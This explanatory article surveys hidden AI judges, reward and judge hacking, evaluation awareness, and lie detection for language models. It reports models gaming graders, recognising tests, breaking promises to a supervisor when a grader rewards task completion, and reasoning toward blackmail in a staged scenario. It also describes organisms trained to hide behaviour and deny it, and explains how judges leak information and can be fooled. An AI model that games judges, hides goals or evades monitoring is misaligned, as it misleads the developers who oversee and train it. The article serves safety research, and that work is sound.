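# Hidden AI judges and the risk that the judged model manipulates them

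## What is a hidden AI judge, and why use one?

An AI judge is a language model that reads an answer from another model, called the judged model, and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use AI judges to train new models, mark tests and search for dangerous behaviour before a release. The judge is often hidden, which means that the judged model does not know at least one of these things: that a judge exists, which model it is, what standard it applies, what it will ask next, or how it reasons.

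Judges make mistakes, and a model that gains from good verdicts may come to produce answers that get better verdicts than they deserve. How often this happens, and what prevents it, depends a good deal on what the judge is used for.

### What judges do

One job for an AI judge is to supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Human raters used to be the usual source of these scores for chat assistants. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model replaces the raters. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this on summaries and dialogue in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and got results comparable to those from human feedback. They also showed that an off-the-shelf model could supply the rewards directly, with no further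 training of its own.

In one Google DeepMind experiment, for example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a model solve competition-style mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). A frozen judge (one that training never updates) voted eight times on whether each final answer was right. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight earned 0.75.

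Judges also mark tests. People use these scores to compare models or decide on a release, and the judged model does not change. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers built tools to get cheap training data, then also used them for evaluation, and later for rewards based on marking schemes. This overlap is convenient, but the test can have the same blind spot as the reward and so fail to expose it.

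Hidden judges are used most elaborately in audits. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released an auditing tool called Petri in October 2025. Petri needs only a short plain-language instruction about what to investigate. An auditor model then makes a plan, plays the part of a user, invents tools and their outputs, and talks to the target model over many turns. It can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach. Afterwards, a separate judge model, which never interacts with the target, scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and other traits. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) calls Petri a leading tool of its kind and describes the same division of labour between auditor, target and judge. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its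 tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

### Why the judge is a model, and often a weaker one

A short program can check a sum or a piece of code with a test suite, but many tasks have no such answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post announcing *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give writing quality, matters of taste and open-ended research as examples, and add that even code that passes its tests can be impossible to maintain. People could judge such work, but only slowly, and training needs verdicts on a great many attempts. A single attempt by an AI agent can now run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, generated 32 answers to each of 64 questions at every training step, so 2,048 answers had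 to be marked before the next step.

Audits face the same limit. Anthropic's reason for automating them with Petri was that models can now do more things than researchers can test by hand. Its first public trial of Petri covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Brown-Cohen and Kenton still see a role for people, who would design the rules under which judges operate and audit the results.

A developer may use a weaker model to judge a stronger one partly because only existing models are available as judges when it trains its next model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current systems to provide the rewards for their successors. A model can also overtake its judge during training. Kenton and colleagues' judge, a small model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 66% of the mathematics problems by itself; the model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it. Cost is another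 reason, since the developer pays for the judge at every step. Bhattarai and colleagues had a large model write the marking schemes once and a cheaper one apply them repeatedly, although the cheaper judge was still bigger than the model it marked.

Trust is the remaining consideration. Researchers who work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, commonly assume a judge that is weak but on our side (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026, *Confirmation Bias*). The judge might be a person or an older model whose behaviour people understand. The strong model is the one they don't yet trust, so its opinion of its own work is worth little.

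### What a developer can hide

Concealing the judge's existence matters most in audits. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so the auditor learns little about how it behaves elsewhere. This is hard to prevent, and Anthropic acknowledges that models can often tell from artificial details that they are being tested. The third version of Petri has an add-on called Dish that runs the audit with the standing instructions and surrounding software of a real deployment.

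A model may also know that it has a judge without knowing which one. Atla, a London company that builds evaluator models, designed an experiment in which the judged model is told its judge's real identity, a false identity, or nothing. The judge doesn't know which of these the model was told. If answers score better when the information is true, the judged model is adapting to that particular judge's preferences. Atla compares this to a student who learns a teacher's grading patterns instead of the subject.

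The grading standard can also be kept secret. Bhattarai and colleagues built questions from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model in training saw only the question, while the judge also saw the answer, the source passage and a list of five to ten weighted criteria. The judge awarded points on each criterion, and the reward was the total divided by the maximum possible. The researchers compare this to an examiner with an answer key.

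Describing a judge as "hidden" is not very informative without specifying what is hidden and from whom. In an audit, the next question is usually hidden from the target because the auditor writes it in response to what the target has just done. The judge's private reasoning is just as easy to hide. Kenton and colleagues' model wrote its solution before the judge read anything, and the judge returned a number to the training algorithm. But the instructions told the model that a judge would evaluate its answer and might be less capable at the task.

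### The physicist and the layperson

The difficulty of judging work by someone who knows more than you is older than language models. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in 2019, gives the example of a physicist who is hired to answer physics questions and paid by how good each answer looks to a layperson. The physicist has a reason to be lazy, and even to be wrong, wherever the layperson cannot tell. An AI system that knows more than its judge is in the same position. The writeup also cites a simulated robot that learned the wrong behaviour in three dimensions because it looked right in the two-dimensional video clip that the human evaluator saw.

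This is generally called reward hacking, which means getting a high training score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task. It is called judge hacking when the errors are made by a judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the incentive to do this is inherent, since convincing a judge is often easier than solving the problem.

In consultancy, the judge hears only one model, which argues for one answer. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the right or the wrong answer at random, so a judge that always defers will be correct half the time. Recchia and colleagues also discuss open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer it defends. This is closer to ordinary use, but it makes deference look better than it is, because a capable model is usually right. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue against each other before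 the judge, and one gains what the other loses.

### Three senses of "manipulation"

People say that a model manipulated its judge in at least three situations, and these call for different evidence.

A judge sometimes makes mistakes without being manipulated. If it fails a third of the problems itself, it will accept some wrong solutions even when the judged model isn't trying to deceive it.

Training can also select for tricks that the model never planned. Among thousands of sampled answers, a few happen to contain a phrase that sways the judge. Those answers score higher, so the algorithm makes the phrase slightly more common in the next batch. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without an opponent, text that impersonated the judge spread this way until it appeared in nearly every answer. The model doesn't need a concept of a judge for this to happen. Similarly, a program trained on a boat-racing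 game learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race, and few people would say it intended to manipulate the scoring.

The third situation is deliberate influence, in which the model reasons about its judge and chooses its answer accordingly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) analyses manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm), and intent separates this case from the last. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a workable definition of intent that doesn't require consciousness or malice: a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective.

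Current models sometimes reason this way. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in March 2026, studied a version of the company's o3 model from before its safety training. In a test about falsified records, its written reasoning included the guess that "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability". *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes another o3 version that was asked for an odd number and given data indicating that the grader rewarded even ones. It ignored the user's request and gave an even number.

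Højmark and colleagues use the term reward-seeking only for models that represent their grader and act on beliefs about what it rewards. They acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp, because a model's awareness of its situation comes in degrees. Their definition suggests testing whether a model's behaviour changes to match when its beliefs about its judge are changed. A habit that training has simply reinforced should persist whatever the model believes.

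### Counting a judge's errors

Measuring how good a judge is requires the ground truth, which is the correct label for each answer, known independently of the judge. Each verdict then has one of four outcomes: the judge accepts a correct answer (a true positive, TP), rejects a wrong one (a true negative, TN), rejects a correct one (a false negative, FN) or accepts a wrong one (a false positive, FP). A false positive, or false acceptance, is the error that a manipulative model would try to cause.

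Take 200 answers, of which 120 are correct. The judge accepts 110 of the correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 110 (TP) | 10 (FN) | 120 |
| Answer wrong | 30 (FP) | 50 (TN) | 80 |

Accuracy is (110 + 50) / 200, or 80%. That sounds respectable for a judge that let through 30 of 80 wrong answers. Accuracy flatters a judge most when one kind of answer dominates: if 180 of the 200 answers were correct, a judge that accepted everything would score 90% and catch nothing. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend a measure that is high only if the judge does well on all four outcomes:

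MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It ranges from −1, where every verdict is wrong, to +1 for a perfect judge, and guessing scores about 0. In the example, it is (110 × 50 − 30 × 10) / √(140 × 120 × 80 × 60) = 5,200 / 8,980, or about 0.58.

Macro-F1 is the other common choice. An F1 score measures how well the judge picks out one class of answer, and macro-F1 averages the scores for the two classes, giving each the same weight however rare it is:

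F1 (correct answers) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 220 / 260 ≈ 0.85

F1 (wrong answers) = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) = 100 / 140 ≈ 0.71

Macro-F1 = (0.85 + 0.71) / 2 ≈ 0.78

Macro F1 figures from different papers may not be comparable, because Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that a second formula is used under the same name. It averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them, and the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. Here they give 0.78 and 0.79.

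Now suppose that with further training the judged model gets better at getting its answers approved but no better at the task, and the judge comes to accept 70 of the 80 wrong answers. The approval rate climbs from 70% to 90%, which looks like steady progress to anyone watching the reward. But MCC drops from 0.58 to about 0.07, barely better than guessing. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiments as a fall in the judge's MCC during training, which they could measure only because mathematics problems have known answers.

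## Does hiding the judge stop a model from playing to it?

Hiding the judge sometimes stops a model from playing to it. Secrecy takes away information that the model could use when it writes an answer, and in one experiment this stopped most of the pandering. But models guess at what they haven't been told, and during training they can learn a good deal about the judge from its scores.

### What each kind of secrecy prevents

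A model that can't tell when it is being judged can't limit its good behaviour to those times. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and will use it 10,000 times if it passes them all. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, whether or not it is being tested, its chance of passing every test is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is strong evidence that the assistant isn't misaligned. If a misaligned assistant can recognise the tests, it behaves well in all 1,000, so the company learns nothing from the result and may then get 10,000 insecure programs.

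Secrecy changes the second case a great deal. On the same numbers, an assistant that can't tell tests from real work has to write insecure code at the same rate, p, in both. The expected number of insecure programs is then

10,000 × p × (1 − p)^1,000

which never exceeds about 3.7, the value when p is roughly one in a thousand. This assumes that the tests catch every insecure program, which real tests won't. Still, the gap between 10,000 and 3.7 explains the appeal of tests that look like ordinary use.

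Hiding the judge's identity is a weaker protection. It stops the model from using what it knows about a particular judge's preferences, but not from exploiting weaknesses that most judges share. Atla gives the example of people's preference for assertive answers, even wrong ones, which models already exploit without knowing who will read their answers.

A secret marking scheme prevents the model from writing to the criteria, for instance by mentioning every listed fact without connecting them. Secret questions prevent it from preparing a consistent story in advance. If the judge keeps its reasoning private, the model can't read which parts of its answer persuaded the judge. From a score of 0.6 alone, it can tell that something was wrong with the answer, but not which part.

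### Can a model work out who its judge is?

Atla's proposed experiment would test this directly by giving the judged model its judge's true name, a false name or no name. In each conversation, the judged model would also guess which model is judging it. With N possible judges, accuracy reliably above 1/N would mean that it has some information about the judge's identity. Atla published this plan without any results.

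Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*. They showed models a single answer, such as a mathematics solution or a news summary, and asked which of five model families had produced it. The models appeared to be best at recognising their own family. On mathematics, GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 for answers by GPT models and at most 0.04 for any other family.

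This may not be recognition. Two of the nine models in the study were GPT models. If the answers were spread evenly across the nine, a model that always replied "GPT" would catch every GPT answer and be right two times out of nine, for an F1 of 0.36. The scores for Claude and Llama models are just as close to 0.36.

There is better evidence that familiarity with a model helps a guesser identify it. Accuracy averaged 33.8% for models released before the guesser's training data ended, but 14.9% for newer ones. Random guessing among the five families would score 20%. A developer's unreleased judge should therefore be hard to identify from its writing. A judge that returns only a number gives the model no writing to use as evidence, but an auditor that asks questions does.

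Models seem to do better when they know which judge they are writing for. Choi and colleagues had each model answer the same questions twice, once with the judge's identity and once without, and the judge picked the answer it preferred. In 19 of 25 pairings of model and judge, the informed answer won more often than it lost. Claude models writing for a DeepSeek judge gained the most, with 3.76 wins per loss, while DeepSeek models did worse with three of the five judges when they knew the judge's identity. The samples were small. If each pairing used 100 questions and had no ties, a ratio of 1.10 wins per loss is about 52 wins to 48, which could easily be chance. Eleven pairings had ratios of 1.5 or more, which would rarely happen by chance.

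But Choi and colleagues compared the right name with no name, so some of the gain could come from naming any judge. Atla's false names would separate the two effects. *When Are Concealment Features Learned?* reports a negative result. Across 2,250 generations, a model followed stated preferences equally well whether they came from reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. Its author cautions that a model can follow a stated preference without forming an internal picture of the evaluator.

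A description of the judge may matter more than the judge's name. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded four models' views on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, keeping only those on which the models' views stayed the same when the questions were reworded. They then described a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's own and asked each model which side it would like to defend. For example, one model that put duty above retribution was given a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. All four models often switched sides to suit the judge, but they rarely switched when the researchers left out the description.

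The vindictive judge was fictional, and the actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to stay objective. Models were more persuasive when they defended what they had initially believed, so pandering may well have lost them wins. The experiment shows that models readily use information about a judge's sympathies, and that withholding it mostly removes the behaviour. It can't show that pandering leads to false acceptance, because the questions have no agreed answers and the models' task was to persuade.

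### Recognising a test

Hiding the judge's existence is harder than hiding its name. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, could separate test prompts from real ones in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. The model's internal activity therefore contained information that distinguished tests from real use, but this doesn't prove that the model acted on it.

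More recent models reason, unprompted, about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario they have been given, which OpenAI calls metagaming. It became more common during a part of o3's training that came before any safety training and included no alignment tasks. Over that period, the share of outputs on alignment tests in which the model recognised that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In some tests, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

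Evaluators can read such reasoning only while models write it down, and OpenAI warns that models may stop doing so. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

A model that suspected a test everywhere would be no better at telling tests from real use, so what matters is how much more often a model suspects a test during tests than during real use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. The two rates come from different models and can't be compared, but both suggest that metagaming is rare in ordinary use.

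OpenAI published a transcript of a model metagaming. The model sees an exam question about a virus and must say whether the text is part of a process that developers use to oversee it. It decides that the question probably comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and tries to recall which answer Redwood's dataset marks as correct. It also notices that the text has markers around it that real users seldom add. At one point it concludes, "We don't know which they have set. We need to guess." According to OpenAI, it guessed wrong about both who had set the question and the answer.

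Recognizing a test also doesn't reliably make a model behave better. In *models may behave worse when eval aware*, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers tested Gemini on three publicly available sets of scenarios. In one, a clinic needs complete patient records to pass an audit, some data are missing, and the model can either admit this or make them up. A judge model then read Gemini's full reasoning for signs that it thought the scenario was staged. In the runs where it clearly did, Gemini behaved unethically barely less often than usual.

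Gemini's behavior depended more on what it thought the scenario was for. It behaved better when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it saw a puzzle or role-play. Faced with an executive's affair and its own imminent deletion, it reasoned that the solution to the puzzle was "undeniably blackmailing Kyle". Google DeepMind stresses that these are correlations. Claude Opus has shown the more familiar pattern of misbehaving less when it voices suspicion. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that models in OpenAI's reinforcement learning often identified alignment tests correctly, reasoned about them at length, and still chose the misaligned action.

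Gemini's results show that a model that recognises a test can behave either better or worse in it than it would in real use. An evaluator therefore can't assume that such a test shows the model's best conduct.

### Whom does the model serve?

A model's suspicion that it is being judged would be less of a problem if the model did what its users wanted regardless. Højmark and colleagues measured whether models do. Usually nobody can tell, because a grader normally rewards what the developer intends, so a model trying to satisfy either one appears to satisfy both. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs under which the grader's rewards and the developer's intentions differed.

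They fine-tuned one copy of a model on about 20 million tokens of invented news articles, memos and papers, in which the grader wanted one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. A second copy read the reverse. None of the documents showed an AI acting on these preferences, since the model might simply have imitated it. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't) − (rate when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't)

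A positive gap means that the model sides with its grader. The method needs both beliefs. In early trials with only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. To check the method, the researchers trained three model organisms (models deliberately given a known behaviour), one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

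They then tested versions of o3 saved early and late in training, again before any safety training. The model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
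| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late version believed that the grader wanted the task finished, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. It kept its word when it believed the grader was honest, so its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also tended to side with the grader on style more often as training went on, while its preferences between the other parties changed little.

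These were unfinished versions of one model, and a released product may behave differently. But gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has released as an open-weight model, also leaned towards the grader, by 33 percentage points on average. After training taught it to reward-hack, the average rose to 86 points.

Keeping the judge out of the test prompt would not have removed the model's beliefs, because it had already absorbed them from documents. A model can also respond to a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentions. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, when neither mentioned a grader, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes.

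### What the reward gives away

In training, even a perfect secret about the judge's name, standard and reasoning would not be enough. The judge has to return a score, and the score depends on the judge's mistakes as well as on the answer. In simplified form,

reward = true quality + judge's error

and the training algorithm receives only the sum. An answer that scores 0.8 on merit and one that scores 0.8 because the judge misread it have the same effect on the model. Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers. Systematic ones don't, so training gradually favours whatever causes them.

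Training can make a feature the judge rewards much more common, even when the judge is hidden. A common form of reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, when the model drifts from its starting point. If a feature adds a fixed amount g to any answer's reward, the ideal result of training multiplies the odds of that feature by e^(g/β), whether or not the model knows the judge's identity. For example, if a phrase appears in 1% of answers before training and adds 0.2 to the judge's score, then with β at 0.05 its odds rise about 55-fold and it ends up in 36% of answers. With β at 0.02, it ends up in more than 99%.

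Each score reveals little. Kenton and colleagues' judge had eight votes, so it could return nine different scores, which is at most 3.2 bits of information per answer. But training requires many answers, and at the 2,048 answers per step in Bhattarai and colleagues' experiment, such a judge would release up to 6,500 bits per step, though much of that would concern the quality of the answers and not the judge.

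The same thing can happen without any reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with digital organisms, in which researchers tried to limit replication rates and measured them in special test episodes. Through selection, the organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast everywhere else.

A model that forms an idea of its grader may learn faster. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Some of the reward had apparently depended on that representation.

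Audits leak much less, since the audited model never receives the verdict. They can still leak through the developer. OpenAI points out that companies turn misconduct they catch in real use into new tests and improve their models against those tests. A model whose misconduct escapes notice has an advantage in that process too, even if the process takes months and nobody intends that result.

### Where secrecy still helps

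Secrecy is most useful for details that change from case to case. If an auditor bases each question on the model's last answer, the model can't have rehearsed a reply. Training may teach the model to evade questions in general, but each reply still has to fit what it has already said. Evasion is even harder when the auditor questions several copies of the model that can't communicate with each other.

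The same reasoning favours Bhattarai and colleagues' arrangement, in which every question had its own secret list of criteria, drawn from a source document. If they had used one list for every question, the model could have learned its surface features and reproduced them. With separate lists, the model can reuse only what the lists have in common, which is partly just good scientific writing, and what it has learned about the judge's habits. Those habits are the weak point, because the same judge will have the same blind spots even if a developer replaces the questions and criteria every day.

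Hiding what depends on a score might do as much good as hiding who awards it. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model learned that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. As training went on, it talked more about being evaluated. This increase did not occur when the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would block deployment and the model had no reason to underperform.

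Choi and colleagues recommend hiding model identities during evaluations, which takes almost no effort. This protects best when the judge is new, returns no text and has never supplied the judged model's reward. Once a developer starts training against that judge, the model can learn the judge's weaknesses even if the judge's identity stays hidden.

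## What can one model find out by questioning another?

Questioning a model is a fairly good way to find its mistakes, because a wrong claim often conflicts with other things the model says. It is a poor way to find lies, because a model with something to hide can deny it, and the denial may read just like an honest one. Researchers who have caught such models have mostly needed other evidence as well as the replies, such as the models' written reasoning, internal activity or training data.

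### Questioning a model about its own claim

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called cross-examination, modeled on how a lawyer questions a witness to try to draw out a contradiction. Despite the name, it involves no debate and no opponent. One model, the examinee, makes a factual claim. A second model, the examiner, questions the examinee and decides whether the claim is true without looking anything up.

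In one example, the examinee's claim was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner's opening questions included who the Greek god of marriage is and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The examinee answered them one at a time, and this time it named Hymenaeus. The examiner then asked a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, and could have continued for up to five rounds. It had to call the claim correct or incorrect, and it rejected the claim because the examinee had contradicted itself. In 9% to 15% of interrogations, the examiner gave no clear verdict, and the researchers counted those claims as rejected.

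An interrogation took six or seven questions on average. Examiners often rephrased the original question. They also asked about facts that the claim implied. For a claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, one examiner asked whether Affleck was known for directing any films.

Cohen and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B, all long out of date, on 1,000 questions from each of four collections (LAMA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA), which include trivia, real users' queries and simple facts about people and places. In one set-up, GPT-3 examined each of its own claims three times and rejected those it found wrong at least twice. Between 79% and 83% of the rejected claims were wrong, and this method caught 71% to 78% of all the wrong claims. When the researchers just asked GPT-3 whether it was sure, it caught only 18% to 23%.

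The researchers credit part of this success to the follow-up questions. Without them, GPT-3's F1 score for wrong claims on Natural Questions fell from 0.78 to 0.68. But the 0.78 came from a vote across three interrogations. A single interrogation with follow-ups also scored about 0.68, so much of the gain may come from repeating the interrogation. On PopQA, a single interrogation with follow-ups scored about four points higher than the version without them.

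### False beliefs that agree

The method depends on a wrong claim contradicting the examinee's other answers, which doesn't always happen. Cohen and colleagues read 96 interrogations. In about 80% of those where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one question falsely.

One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When the examiner asked how many there were, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges at each. The examinee had consistently described a cube, so more questions about edges and corners might never have produced a contradiction.

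An examiner is especially likely to miss an examinee's false belief when both are the same model, since it probably holds the same belief. A weak judge questioning a stronger model has a similar problem because it depends on that model for the facts it needs to spot the mistake. The examinee's false answers can also count against a true claim. They appeared in 45% of the cases where the examiner wrongly rejected one.

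### Errors and lies

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the words as a reflex, without any belief on the matter.

An interrogator can check a model's claim for errors by comparing it with the ground truth. To check for lies, it has to compare the claim with what the model believes, and it has no reference record of those beliefs. Testing for consistency doesn't help much, because an honest model with muddled knowledge will contradict itself and a lying model can keep its story straight.

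In one test that resembles lie detection, Cohen and colleagues asked models to make deliberately false claims, then had an examiner question them. With three interrogations per claim, ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of these claims. But the researchers had asked the examinee only to state a falsehood, not to defend it, so it had no particular reason to keep lying when questioned.

### Asking about something else

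Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, found a way to question a suspected liar without needing a contradiction or even the truth. After the suspicious answer, the interrogator asks 50 fixed yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with it. For each question i, it records how strongly the model leans towards "yes":

xᵢ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A simple classifier then combines the 50 numbers into a probability that the earlier answer was a lie:

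P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₅₀x₅₀))

The classifier learns the weights w and the constant b from examples of lies and honest answers. This works only if lying changes how a model answers unrelated questions. To escape detection, a model would have to identify which answers the classifier associates with lying, and the questions give little hint of that.

The method reached an AUROC of 0.76 for lies told in pursuit of a goal. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

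Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute take a more direct approach by asking the model whether it lied in its last message. They use a probe to read the model's internal activity as it answers yes or no, rather than relying on the answer itself. To train this Did-You-Lie probe, they asked models which country a famous city is in and told them to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it.

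### Lying on instruction and lying from training

The researchers compared four detectors: their own probe, the unrelated questions, an earlier probe called Apollo, and a judge. Apollo reads the model's activity during the suspicious answer and needs no follow-up question. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the whole conversation and the model's written reasoning, but not any instructions telling the model to lie. It rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model was lying, and the researchers counted 8 or more as a lie.

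In the first test, prompts led 31 open-weight models to lie. The models ranged from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The researchers kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so it presumably knew the truth when it lied. Half of the lying prompts also included an instruction to keep up the lie if challenged. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, which is encouraging because those are the models people most need to check.

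The second test used lies that came from training. The researchers built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models, each with a hidden behaviour that it denied when asked. Some assumed that the user was a woman, some made deliberate mistakes on maths questions asked in English, and others invented citations in answers about AI safety.

Earlier studies had used similar organisms without much evidence that the models believed what they were supposedly hiding. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only answers in which the written reasoning showed the belief. They also looked for signs of the belief in tasks that didn't mention it. One organism used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente" when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, even though it said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly. On new tasks of this kind, the gender organisms built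 on the newer Qwen model acted on the assumed gender 78% of the time.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels honest. Guessing scores 0.5. The figures are medians, except in the judge's first entry, which gives its scores on the two Qwen models before the researchers turned them into organisms.

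| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |

Part of the fall is due to the thresholds the researchers used to separate lies from honest answers. They set each one so that the detector would flag about 1% of ordinary chat replies, and those thresholds worked poorly on the organisms. Measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, both probes still scored 0.75 on the organisms, and the detector that used unrelated questions scored 0.62.

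The detectors also seem to fail for different reasons. In another test, an ordinary Qwen model received the instructions about the user's gender in a prompt, with no extra training. Apollo and the unrelated questions still scored close to chance, so they apparently can't detect this sort of lie however it arises. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the same test, which suggests that training the behaviour into the organisms made the lies harder for it to detect.

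The judge's score of 0.82 overstates how well it can detect hidden beliefs. The researchers had trained the model organisms to write what they were hiding in their reasoning, then discarded any answer where the belief didn't show. The judge read that reasoning, so it always had the evidence. A model that had learned to conceal something in ordinary training might never write it down. The judge's result on Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no private reasoning, suggests it would do much worse in that case. It scored 0.53, and that test covered only lies told on instruction.

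Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a more general difficulty. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first establish what it believes, which is already a kind of lie detection. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose, and these may be easier to catch than the rest.

### False confessions

A confession isn't reliable evidence either. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about objectives and training to the standard version of Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had given a hidden objective. It confessed falsely on four of them. For instance, it answered yes when asked if it had a hidden objective and if it had a goal it wasn't meant to disclose to users, but no when asked if it had a "secret objective", which means the same thing. Several of the 22 questions asked about harmless aims, such as being helpful, for which "yes" is the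 right answer. Excluding those, the rate of false confession was about a quarter.

The researchers put the same questions to another Llama model, which other researchers had trained to exploit errors in how its answers were scored. It admitted this on three of the eleven questions whose true answer was "yes". It also confessed to a secret objective of taking over the world, which it had not been trained to have. The most obvious question, whether the model had a hidden objective, didn't distinguish the two models because both said yes.

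False confessions matter most when real hidden objectives are rare. If an auditor questions 100 models, the only one with a hidden objective always admits it, and the other 99 each confess falsely 18% of the time (4 in 22), then about 18 of those 99 will confess too. Only about one confession in 19 will be true.

The rate of false confessions varies widely between models. Asked about four behaviours it had not been trained to have, Llama confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, but two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. At 2.5%, only two or three of the 99 innocent models would confess. An interrogator should therefore question an unmodified model first, to measure how often it confesses falsely. Llama's high rate also casts doubt on earlier research, because many existing model organisms were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and a model that describes itself this unreliably may not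 know what it is supposed to be hiding.

### The same denial, true and false

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built an organism that denies having a hidden goal, which is a lie only with some users. Its instructions say whether the user is an enterprise or a free customer. When enterprise customers ask about GPUs, the chips that run AI models, it steers them towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and denies having this goal. It has no such goal with free customers, so its denials to them are true. In tests, it recommended Bird Labs for 158 of 159 GPU questions from enterprise customers and none of the 159 from free ones.

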